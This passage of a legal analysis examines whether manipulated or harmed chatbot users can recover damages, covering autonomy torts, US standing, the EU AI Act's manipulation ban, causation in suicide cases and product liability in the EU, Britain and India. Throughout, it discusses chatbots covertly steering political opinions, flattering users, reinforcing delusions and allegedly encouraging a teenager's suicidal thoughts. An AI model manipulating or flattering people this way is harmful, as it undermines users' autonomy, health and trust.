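Under *Rothwell*, the asbestos case, damage means being worse off physically or economically, and the voter is not worse off in either way. To find damage, a judge would have to compare the voter's opinions with those the voter would otherwise have held, and call the difference a loss. That comparison makes sense for a broken leg because everyone agrees what a healthy leg is like, but there is no such standard for opinions on nuclear power. If the voter had also given £200 to a campaign against the power station, that would be a financial loss, but the voter would face the same obstacles as the investor.

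English judges once came close to compensating lost autonomy in negligence. In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital* (2003), a woman with severely impaired sight chose to be sterilised because she feared she could not look after a child. The surgeon was careless, and she later had a healthy son. The House of Lords refused her the cost of raising him, but awarded £15,000 because she had lost the chance to live as she had planned. Judges have not extended this award to other cases of lost choice. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), a patient died after an operation whose risks his doctors had not properly explained, and the Court of Appeal refused to add a separate sum for his loss of autonomy. A voter deceived by an AI would have a weaker case than either patient, since the deception involves no pregnancy, operation or other physical event.

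### Wrongs that need no proof of loss

Battery and false imprisonment protect people's choices even when nobody is worse off. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a paralysed woman asked her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. The hospital refused for months. The judge held that she was capable of making the decision and that the hospital had treated her unlawfully, and awarded her £100. The smoker's situation is similar because someone else overrode a personal choice to protect the smoker's health.

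In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), the House of Lords said that people can sue for false imprisonment even if they did not know they were confined, but should normally expect only nominal damages. The voter also did not know what was happening. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office had detained foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. The Supreme Court held the detention unlawful but awarded each claimant only £1, because the Home Office would have lawfully detained them anyway. A voter who would have turned against nuclear power even without the chatbot could hardly expect more than nominal damages.

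Privacy law is a closer comparison because it does not require physical interference. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), English courts compensated victims of newspaper phone hacking for losing control of their private information, separately from any distress. Courts can also create new torts of this kind, as Ontario's Court of Appeal did in *Jones v Tsige* (2012) when it recognised intrusion upon seclusion. A bank employee had looked at the account records of her partner's former wife at least 174 times, and the court awarded the former wife C$10,000 although she had lost no money.

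Mental self-determination, meaning control over how one forms beliefs and makes decisions, could in principle join these interests, but it is hard to define what would infringe it. Touching someone and reading their bank records are fairly definite acts, whereas people influence one another's minds whenever they talk, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) warns that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad, and proposes banning the worst practices first. Secretly instructing an AI to change users' political opinions would be a good candidate. A court could establish that wrong from the company's instructions, without deciding how each user came to an opinion.

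German courts protect a general right of personality as one of the "other rights" in section 823(1). They use it mainly for privacy, reputation and a person's image, and award money only for serious infringements that they cannot put right in another way. A hidden campaign to change a voter's opinions would be a new kind of infringement. In France, the voter could claim for moral harm. Courts there already compensate people for an invasion of privacy without further proof of harm, and a sympathetic judge might award the voter a symbolic euro.

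### Concrete injury in American federal courts

In the United States, a new legal right might not be enough to let people sue in federal court. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, so claimants must show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because it compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing the match on his credit report.

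The company had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of these people to businesses. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that only they could sue over the inaccurate files. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete injury, even though Congress had given them a right to have the company take care that their files were accurate. The majority required an injury to closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Bodily injury and lost money qualify, as do some intangible harms, such as damage to reputation and the disclosure of private information.

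Even if Congress let every secretly manipulated user sue for $1,000, the voter would still have to satisfy this test in federal court. The voter could compare the harm to fraud, but fraud traditionally requires a loss. Intrusion upon seclusion is another possible comparison, but the chatbot did not pry into anything. Justice Thomas argued in his *TransUnion* dissent that the violation of a person's own legal right should be enough to sue. State courts do not have to follow the majority's rule, so some might hear the claim.

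### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union prohibits some manipulative AI outright. Under article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, an authority must establish five things:

1. Someone has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
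3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

The prohibition applies even if the company did not intend the harm, so it is broader than the English torts of deceit and deliberate injury. It could cover the investor and the deluded user. Its application to the voter is doubtful, because a vote is a decision but a change of opinion alone is not yet one. The Act's introductory text also describes significant harm mainly as harm to physical health, mental health and financial interests, though it does not clearly exclude other kinds.

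The smoker's chatbot is almost certainly lawful under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission discusses a very similar example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission concludes that this chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is unpleasant. Article 5 therefore protects people from manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

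The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent harm from months of conversations that each seem insignificant. An official who read any one of the voter's chats might find only a passing remark about nuclear waste.

A person who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority can fine the company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The victim receives none of this, and the Act gives victims no right to damages. In Germany, a victim could argue that article 5 is a protective statute under section 823(2) of the Civil Code. That might help the investor, who has lost money, but the voter would still have no loss to claim for.

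### Harm to an election

Hidden persuasion that hardly matters to any one voter could still matter a great deal to a country. If a company's instructions to a chatbot changed the votes of 1% of a million users, those 10,000 votes could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues make a similar point about the small effect they found. Yet each of the 10,000 voters still had one vote and cast it as they wished. Supporters of the losing side who never used the chatbot may have the most reason to complain.

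Group claims help when many people have each lost £20, because one case can recover the total, but they do not help a million voters who have no legally recognised loss. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a claimant sought to represent more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked in secret, and suggested £750 for each. The UK Supreme Court stopped the case because the data protection statute required proof of damage to each individual. American federal courts similarly refuse to hear grievances that a claimant shares equally with the whole public.

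Election law is better suited to collective harm than tort law. In 2015 four voters persuaded an English election court to cancel the election of the mayor of Tower Hamlets in London, partly because a letter from Muslim clerics had put improper spiritual pressure on voters. The four did not have to prove any loss of their own. But such a case concerns misconduct by or for a candidate, and it must begin within weeks of the vote. If a company steered opinions for its own reasons, its conduct might not be discovered in that time.

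### The free-speech objection

Liability for changing people's opinions would treat persuasion as an injury. To award damages to the voter, a jury would have to decide that opposing a nuclear power station was a harm, and juries in different towns would disagree. A ban on emotional appeals would also cover works like *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which helped turn many readers against slavery by appealing to their pity and guilt. Governments would also be tempted to find manipulation mainly in chatbots that criticised them.

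Liability would also harm users. A company could not predict which sentence might lead to a lawsuit, so it would probably make its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The experiments suggest that chatbots persuade largely by supplying information, and people have a right to seek it. In *Lamont v Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them.

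American courts have protected even cruel speech and false speech. In *Snyder v Phelps* (2011), a church picketed near a marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded the marine's father millions of dollars, but the Supreme Court held by eight to one that the church was not liable, because its signs concerned public issues. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the court held that a man could not be convicted for lying about winning the Medal of Honor. If the law protects those speakers, it is hard to see how an accurate remark about nuclear waste could lead to damages.

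Users have an interest in receiving information whether or not a human wrote it, so the objection has force even if a chatbot's output is not speech, a question that the judge in *Garcia* left open at an early stage. The better reply is that free debate depends on people being able to judge who is trying to persuade them. Readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* knew that they were reading a novel against slavery, but the voter did not know that the chatbot had instructions on nuclear power, and so had no reason to look for the other side. A rule against such secrecy would apply equally to companies for and against nuclear power.

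The law already restricts some persuasion, such as fraud and undue influence, but mostly to protect money and property. European courts accept wider limits on political speech than American courts do. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight.

Warning users about AI persuasion would restrict speech less than making companies pay for it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning before a conversation gave people some protection. The warning would have to mention the attempt to persuade, because a label that says only that the user is talking to an AI may not be enough. Krook cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust.

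The objection is convincing against damages for a changed opinion, especially in the United States. It is much weaker against a duty to disclose that a chatbot has instructions to promote a political position. An American court would still examine that duty closely, because it would force companies to speak, but the court would not have to decide whether the voter's new opinion was worse than the old one.

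## Causation when the user makes the final choice

A claimant with a diagnosed illness or a provable financial loss must still show that the company's fault caused it. This is difficult when a chatbot does harm by influencing someone's decisions. The investor chose to send the money, and the deluded user chose to buy the laboratory equipment. The company can argue that they would have done so anyway, or that their choices relieve it of responsibility.

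### Factual and legal causation

The usual test of factual causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's fault. If the investor would have bought the turbine shares even knowing the correct profit, the false figure made no difference and the claim fails. Californian courts ask instead whether the fault was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects causation to be the deciding issue in the negligence claims over deaths linked to ChatGPT.

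Legal causation concerns whether a later event should relieve the defendant of liability. Suppose a careless driver breaks a man's ankle, and the man later climbs a ladder on crutches for a bet and falls. He would not have fallen but for the driver's carelessness, yet few people would make the driver pay for the second injury. Americans often call legal causation "proximate cause", which *Tortious Inducement to Suicide* describes as "only a synonym for public policy". That is largely right, because no experiment could show who ought to bear the loss.

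The chatbot's own unpredictable output could also count as a later event. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child. Courts usually still hold a careless adult liable when a child's deliberate act completed the harm so, by analogy, a developer could not rely on its model's autonomy alone to escape liability.

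The investor's decision to invest would not normally defeat a claim for misstatement or deceit. Both torts concern harm caused by relying on a statement, so no claim could succeed if reliance itself broke the chain of causation. But if the investor learned the true profit and then put in another £10,000, any loss of that money would probably be the investor's own responsibility.

### Suicide in English law

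The leading English case is *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008). In 1996, a machine at a car factory struck Thomas Corr on the head. He became severely depressed and took his own life six years later. His employer accepted responsibility for the accident but not for his death. The House of Lords ruled for his widow. Corr had known what he was doing, but Lord Bingham did not regard the death as "a voluntary, informed decision" by a man of sound mind, because depression had impaired his judgement. As the law firm Thompsons explains, his widow had to show that depression was foreseeable, not that suicide was.

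If a company is liable for a user's delusional illness, it could also be liable for a suicide that results from the illness. A healthy user's decision is harder to classify. According to i-law's digest of *Corr*, the rule on intervening acts exists because it would be unfair to hold a defendant liable for an informed choice that an adult of sound mind makes about their own future. A user who acts on a chatbot's lie has not made an informed choice, but one who gives in after a chatbot repeatedly makes them feel guilty may know all the facts, and would have to argue that the choice was not voluntary. English courts have not yet decided whether manipulation without illness is enough to make the company liable for what the user chose to do.

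A voluntary choice does not break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against that choice. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk but failed to take a simple precaution, and he killed himself. A doctor had found no mental illness, but the House of Lords still held the police liable. It halved the damages because the man shared responsibility for his death. A wellbeing app that promised to respond to suicidal messages might owe a similar duty.

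### Suicide in American law

American courts began with a much stricter rule. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself months later. The US Supreme Court held that the legal cause of death was "his own immediate act", not the railway's negligence.

A Californian court rejected that approach in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family alleged that threats and accusations had driven a man to suicide. The court suspected that the older decisions reflected English common law, which treated suicide as a crime, as California never had. It held that a defendant who intentionally causes serious distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if no one could have foreseen the death. A careless defendant is liable only if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable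 impulse to commit suicide. The person may have understood what they were doing, but must have been unable to decide against it.

Companies rarely intend their chatbots to distress users, so the family of a user who died would normally have to meet the stricter test that applies to carelessness, unless a later court relaxed it.

Tennessee still generally treats suicide as breaking the chain of causation if the person had the power of choice, and courts in Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, New Hampshire and Vermont have stated similar rules. In *Cotten v. Wilson* (2019), a psychiatrist showed his former girlfriend a gun and put it back in an unlocked cabinet. She had attempted suicide ten months earlier, and two weeks after he showed her the gun, she used it to kill herself. The Tennessee Supreme Court, with one judge dissenting, rejected her estate's claim because the evidence did not show that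 her suicide was a reasonably foreseeable probability.

In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), the Washington Supreme Court was more generous to claimants. The families of four people aged 17 to 27 who died by suicide alleged that Amazon had sold the four a toxic chemical, recommended products that could assist a suicide, and continued selling the chemical after bereaved parents complained. The court held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation and that a jury should decide whether the deaths were foreseeable. It had to assume that the allegations were true, so Amazon may still win at trial. The privacy group EPIC had argued that Amazon's tracking of customers undermined the company's claim that it could not know who was vulnerable (EPIC, *Washington Supreme Court Allows "Suicide Kit" Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*, 2026).

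A chatbot company may know far more about a user than a shop knows about a customer. In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. This could help OpenAI argue that it did not breach its duty, because it is evidence of some care. But it also suggests that the software repeatedly detected the danger, which could make it harder to argue that his death was unforeseeable.

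### Why successful manipulation is hard to prove

The more thoroughly a chatbot manipulates someone, the less voluntary the resulting act is, but the transcript may also contain less evidence of pressure. Suppose one user objects to a risky purchase ten times before giving in. The chat log records the objections and the messages that overcame them. Another user, after months of flattery, writes, "I have thought about this carefully and it is what I want." The second user may have lost more control, but the company will quote that sentence as proof that the choice was free.

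Someone who had thought carefully could say the same sentence. A court that treated enthusiasm as a sign of manipulation would leave the company with no way to defend itself. Better evidence would come from outside the conversation, such as how the user made decisions before, whether the new plan conflicted with long-held aims, and whether friends noticed a change. A diagnosis also helps, because a psychiatrist can explain how the illness affected the user's judgement, but the investor has none of this evidence.

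### From a population to one claimant

Statistics can show that a product harms people without showing whom it has harmed. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 people develop a certain psychiatric illness in a year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 3. These figures are invented, since the existing evidence on chatbots and psychosis does not establish such a rate. Among 10,000 users there would be 30 cases, of which 20 would have happened anyway. The share attributable to the chatbot is:

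(3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 1/3, or about 33%

English civil courts require proof on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the claimant's account must be more likely than not to be true. On these statistics alone, each of the 30 users has only a one-in-three chance of being among the 10 whom the chatbot made ill, so all 30 would lose. If each illness were worth £30,000 in damages, the company would pay nothing for the £300,000 of harm it caused.

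The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Users and non-users are otherwise alike. If people who are already becoming ill use chatbots more, the true share is lower.
- The chatbot does not prevent the illness in anyone. If it protected some users, it must have caused more than 10 of the 30 cases.
- The extra cases are people who would otherwise have stayed well that year, and the chatbot did not merely bring forward or worsen an illness in the other 20.
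- Nothing distinguishes the claimant from the other users who became ill.

The rate should also be compared with the rate for a carefully designed chatbot. If that chatbot would still have raised the rate to 2.5 per 1,000, the company's carelessness would have caused only 5 of the 30 cases, or one in six.

Statistics alone could not prove causation unless the rate of illness more than doubled, and English judges have disagreed about whether even that would be enough without evidence about the individual. If the rate among 10,000 users rose from 2 to 5 per 1,000 and a court accepted the statistics as proof, all 50 ill users could recover in full, although 20 would have become ill anyway. The company would pay £1.5 million for £900,000 of harm. Awarding each user a share that matched the probability would avoid both undercompensation and overcompensation, but English courts have generally refused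 to do this for personal injury.

Individual evidence can make a large difference. A user's case is much stronger than average if they had no psychiatric history and fell ill after weeks of sleepless chatting, with a delusion that the chatbot had first suggested. It is much weaker than average if their delusions began before they opened an account.

### Missing records and simulations

The Taskforce considers several ways to deal with gaps in the evidence. If a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, a court can view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a claim over a crew member's deafness, because the shipping company had failed to measure the noise on its vessels. Mandagere explains that a court might do the same if an application developer failed to record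 inputs it should have recorded. However, a company that deleted chats to comply with privacy law would have a good explanation for the missing evidence.

A&O Shearman note that experts could also run simulations to compare a chatbot's behaviour with different inputs or safeguards. If they replayed the deluded user's messages 1,000 times with an added safeguard, and the chatbot stopped endorsing the delusion in 900 runs, this would be good evidence of what a careful chatbot would have written, but it would not show how the user would have responded. After the first different answer, the user might have argued, gone to bed or switched to another chatbot. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns of a similar problem in medical cases, where it may be hard to recreate what proper use of an AI tool would have produced.

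### Exceptions to the but-for test

English courts sometimes accept a *material contribution* to the damage instead of but-for causation. Suppose three companies' chatbots carelessly reinforce the same delusion, and any two of them would have been enough to make the user ill. Each company can truthfully say that the illness would have happened without its chatbot. Mishcon de Reya explain that when no single breach was necessary or sufficient, it may be enough that each one contributed. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

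The exception may not help a user whose other troubles were nobody's fault, such as a divorce, because Mandagere's account of the Taskforce's statement limits it to cases with several wrongdoers. The Court of Appeal was less strict in *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), where poor hospital care and a natural illness had together weakened a patient until she choked. A court that followed *Bailey* could hold a chatbot company liable if its product and the divorce had together brought on the disorder.

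The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers exposed to asbestos by several employers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, and scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused it. The court held it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to take a different approach to causation too. A&O Shearman add that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, though some argue they should.

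This approach would let all 30 ill users succeed. But courts have kept the exception narrow, and it fits psychiatric illness poorly because such illness has many unrelated causes. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen. Four other conditions could also have caused the damage, and the House of Lords refused to hold the hospital liable merely because it had added a fifth possible cause. The opacity of AI adds to the problem, but even if engineers could explain every word that a chatbot wrote, they could not say what the user would otherwise have done. The European Union's new product liability directive eases some of these difficulties with presumptions in the claimant's favour.

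### Contributory negligence

A claimant who proves causation may still lose part of the award through contributory negligence. Mishcon de Reya cite the Taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. Excessive reliance on a chatbot could have the same effect if, for example, the deluded user trusted its reassurances and ignored the sister's advice to see a doctor.

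Reducing damages because the user ignored the sister's advice would be fair only if the user could still have followed it. In *Tate*, the Californian court thought it would be anomalous to blame someone for an involuntary act that the defendant had caused. In *Corr*, Lord Scott would have reduced the widow's damages by 20%, while Lord Bingham would have deducted nothing. A court could sensibly treat carelessness before the illness began differently from decisions that the illness affected. It should also hesitate to blame a user for trusting a chatbot that its maker had designed to win trust.

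The consequences can be harsher in the United States, where a few states, including Maryland, refuse any compensation to a claimant who was even slightly at fault. Many others refuse it once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

### An experiment with mock jurors

Jurors who blame an AI system have to shift that blame elsewhere, because the system cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. They then learned that the system could not bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

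Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 (73%) usable verdicts that blamed the system, people assigned more fault to the victim, the user or both once the system was excluded. This was partly because people scaled up everyone's share to reach 100%. After allowing for that, they still assigned a disproportionate share to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

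One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI could not be assigned fault, the participant's figures were 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. If the victim had lost $100,000, their larger share of the fault would have cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000, although the facts were the same.

In the last stage, participants learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect payments. Some were told that a victim with at least 50% of the fault would receive nothing. Few changed their verdicts enough to avoid this result. The rule raised the share of verdicts that put the victim's fault below 50% by an estimated 4.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.0 to 12.5, so it may have had no effect. One participant reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and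 gave the same reasons as before. Across all four threshold rules, two of which concerned how much each defendant had to pay, the average shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 points.

A fault bar could therefore cost victims a great deal. In the weight-loss case, participants gave the victim 64.3% of the fault on average before they learned about the rules. A victim with that share and a $100,000 loss would receive $35,700 in a state that only reduces awards, but nothing in a state with a 50% bar. Real jurors may adjust the victim's share more than these participants did. Best and Donohue's earlier study of actual verdicts found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim's share above half, though other differences between the states might explain this.

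The participants all had university degrees, read short written descriptions, and did not discuss their verdicts with other jurors. In each case, the victim and the AI user were also different people. The investor and the deluded user are each both victim and AI user, so blame shifted to either role would reduce their compensation. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims recover their full award from any careless deployer or user of generative AI. That would protect someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot, but it would not restore money a jury had deducted for the claimant's own use of one.

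## What product liability adds and leaves out

The deluded user's negligence claim requires proof that someone at the company was careless. Under product liability, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the damage the defect causes, however careful the manufacturer was. If a kettle's handle comes off and boiling water scalds someone, the injured person has to prove that the kettle was defective, but not that anyone at the factory was careless.

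A kettle has a manufacturing defect if a worker glued its handle on badly, and a design defect if the handle is too weak on every kettle of that model. It can also be defective if the maker did not warn buyers of a hidden danger. Claims about chatbots mostly allege bad design or missing warnings, because every user gets the same model. For design claims, many American states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to showing that the company was careless.

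Product liability removes the need to prove fault, but it does not widen the kinds of damage the law compensates. The statutes in Europe, Britain and India each list the damage they cover, and they omit some losses that negligence law covers. The investor might recover the £40,000 through a claim for negligent misstatement, but could not recover it under any of the three statutes.

### The European Union's new directive

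The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It requires member states to pass matching national laws by 9 December 2026. Its articles contain the binding rules, and numbered recitals explain how to interpret them.

Software is a product under article 4, and recital 13 confirms that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or online. The directive covers products that businesses supply for free, so users of a free chatbot have the same protection as subscribers. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

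The developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on the product. If one company's defective model makes another company's companion app defective, the user can claim the full amount from either company. In a claim for misstatement, by contrast, a developer whose model appears under another brand has usually made no statement to the user. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the user can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

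A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and misuse, its ability to learn after sale, and the needs of its intended users. An app for people in distress therefore has to be safe for them. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and article 15 prevents companies from excluding liability in their terms of service. The small print that might defeat the investor's negligence claim would help a company much less against the deluded user's product liability claim.

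The directive is far less generous about damage. Article 6 covers "only" three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

According to Recital 21, psychological damage counts only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the victim's general state of health, and could require treatment. The deluded user meets this test. Article 6 also covers all material losses that result from the injury, so the user could claim the lost wages and probably the money spent after the illness began. Compensation for suffering depends on national law.

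The investor cannot use the directive, because under recital 24 pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. The companion user and the voter cannot use it either, because they have not suffered any of the kinds of damage it lists. A user whose AI assistant deletes the only copies of some family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but could not claim anything for friendships lost because of the assistant.

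Under Recital 27, national law determines whether people who suffer because of someone else's injury can claim. The sister would therefore have the best chance in countries such as Germany and France, which already allow relatives' claims more readily than England does.

Member states may not add to the directive's list of damage for product claims, because article 3 forbids rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's. France, for example, cannot add distress without illness. But the directive does not affect other kinds of claim, so a French user of an AI companion can still sue under the Civil Code, but must prove fault.

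### Easier proof

Under article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as chat logs and test results. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the damage the claimant suffered. A claimant could argue that the AI Act's ban on manipulation is such a rule.

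Article 10 makes causation easier to prove in two ways. Once a claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect. The current evidence on chatbots and psychosis is probably too limited to meet that test. Alternatively, if scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect is a likely cause. Recital 48 gives the link between a medicine and the onset of a health condition as an example of complexity, and the link between a chatbot and a delusional disorder is similar.

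It is unclear how much this would help. In the earlier invented example, there was only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot had caused any given user's illness. If "likely" means more likely than not, these users would still lose without further evidence about their own cases. The rule should make more difference in countries such as Germany, where judges normally require more certainty than English judges do. The company may also rebut any of these presumptions.

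A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. The maker of a sycophantic chatbot launched today would struggle to prove this, because OpenAI publicly described sycophancy in 2025. The user's fault can still reduce the award.

### Chatbots already on sale

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which do not make clear whether software is a product. A cutoff based on release date suits kettles better than chatbots, which a company may launch once and then change every few weeks.

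Suppose a companion app has been on sale in Germany since 2024. In March 2027 its maker installs a new model that remembers old conversations and flatters users more, and in May a user falls ill. The company will point out that "placing on the market" means the *first* supply in the European Union, which was in 2024. It can add that article 17 expressly restarts the time limit for a substantially modified product, while article 2, which sets out the products the directive covers, does not mention modifications.

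The user can rely on recitals 39, 40 and 58, which treat a substantially modified product as essentially new, even if the modification is a software update. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. The new model would probably meet this test, but a spelling correction in the app would not. The user has the better argument, because the company's reading could keep a chatbot launched in 2024 outside the directive indefinitely, however much it changed.

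Under this definition, a company that predicted in its first risk assessment that later models would be more persuasive could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. Twenty small updates might also together produce a much more flattering chatbot, even though none was substantial by itself.

A different argument might help new customers. European product rules usually treat each item separately, so a car that leaves the factory in 2027 is a new product even if its design dates from 2024. Someone who opened a chatbot account in 2027 could argue that their access is also a new product. But all users of an online chatbot share one system, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat each account as a separate item.

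Once the directive does apply, a company cannot defend itself by showing that the defect arrived in a later update under its control.

### Information and software

Recital 13 also provides that information is not a product, and that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A chatbot is software, but its output is text. A company could therefore argue that a manipulative reply is information, for which the directive does not make it liable.

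Earlier cases about printed advice support the company. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a skin reaction. The European Court of Justice held under the 1985 rules that the newspaper was not a defective product. In *Winter v G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two Americans needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It said that aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because they were like a compass. It also suggested that software that failed to do its job might be a product.

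There is a good argument that chatbots differ from newspapers. A newspaper's text is fixed before anyone buys a copy and is the same for every reader, but a chatbot's software generates each reply as it runs, partly from the user's own messages. Recital 13 states that software can cause damage "through its execution", and under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. If courts treated every reply as information, a chatbot could hardly ever be defective, since replies are almost all it produces, and the decision to include AI systems would have little effect on chatbots.

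A court could distinguish a complaint about a particular statement from a complaint about how the system behaves. If a chatbot once told a healthy user that great minds need little rest, the complaint would be about that statement. If it agreed for three months with whatever an increasingly ill person wrote, the exact wording would hardly matter, because the complaint would be about a tendency that engineers can measure and reduce. This approach favours the deluded user. It is less clear how a court would treat someone who poisoned herself after a single wrong answer about diet, because the answer resembles the horseradish column but came from a fault in the software. The European Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

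### Britain's Consumer Protection Act

Britain implemented the 1985 rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It has since left the European Union, so it need not adopt the new ones. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". A chatbot built into a toy could make the toy defective, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the Act probably does not cover pure software. The deluded user downloaded an app or opened a website, so they would probably have no claim under the Act.

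In 2025 the Law Commission announced a review of product liability law, partly because of digital products and AI. If Parliament simply added software to the Act's definition of a product, the deluded user could claim without proving carelessness. The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and its definition of personal injury includes "any other impairment of a person's physical or mental condition". The companion user might argue that dependency is such an impairment, but English judges would probably still require a recognised psychiatric illness. The investor would have no claim under the Act, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

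### India's Consumer Protection Act

India first put product liability into statute in its Consumer Protection Act 2019. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, consider the Act's definitions wide enough to cover AI. They think model developers could count as manufacturers, and companies that use the models to serve customers as service providers. They have seen no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts, which they attribute partly to low public awareness.

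The Act covers emotional distress only when it is "attendant to" personal injury, illness or damage to property, so its mention of distress makes it look broader, compared with the European rules, than it is. Someone whose kitchen burns down after a chatbot gives faulty wiring instructions could claim for the distress as well as the damage. The companion user's loneliness does not accompany any other injury, so the Act does not cover it.

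The definition of harm also excludes commercial or economic loss, including "any direct, incidental or consequential loss", which rules out the investor's claim. The exclusion could even bar the deluded user's claim for wages, although another part of the definition covers losses that result from an illness. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, and the more sensible reading is that the exclusion covers business losses, not wages lost through illness.

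Kumar and colleagues point out that the Act does not cover free services, which may exclude many chatbot users. But it also gives paying customers a remedy for deficient services. They suggest this could cover false information about a refund policy, as in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. An investor who paid for an advice service might try to claim the same remedy.

The table assumes that the user can prove a defect that caused the harm, and that Britain has extended its Act to software.

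| User | EU directive | Britain's Act | India's Act, product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | No | No | No |
| Deluded user | Yes | Yes | Yes for the illness if the app was not free; wages less certain |
| Companion user | No | Unlikely | No |
| Voter | No | No | No |
| Sister | Depends on the country | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### *Garcia v Character Technologies*

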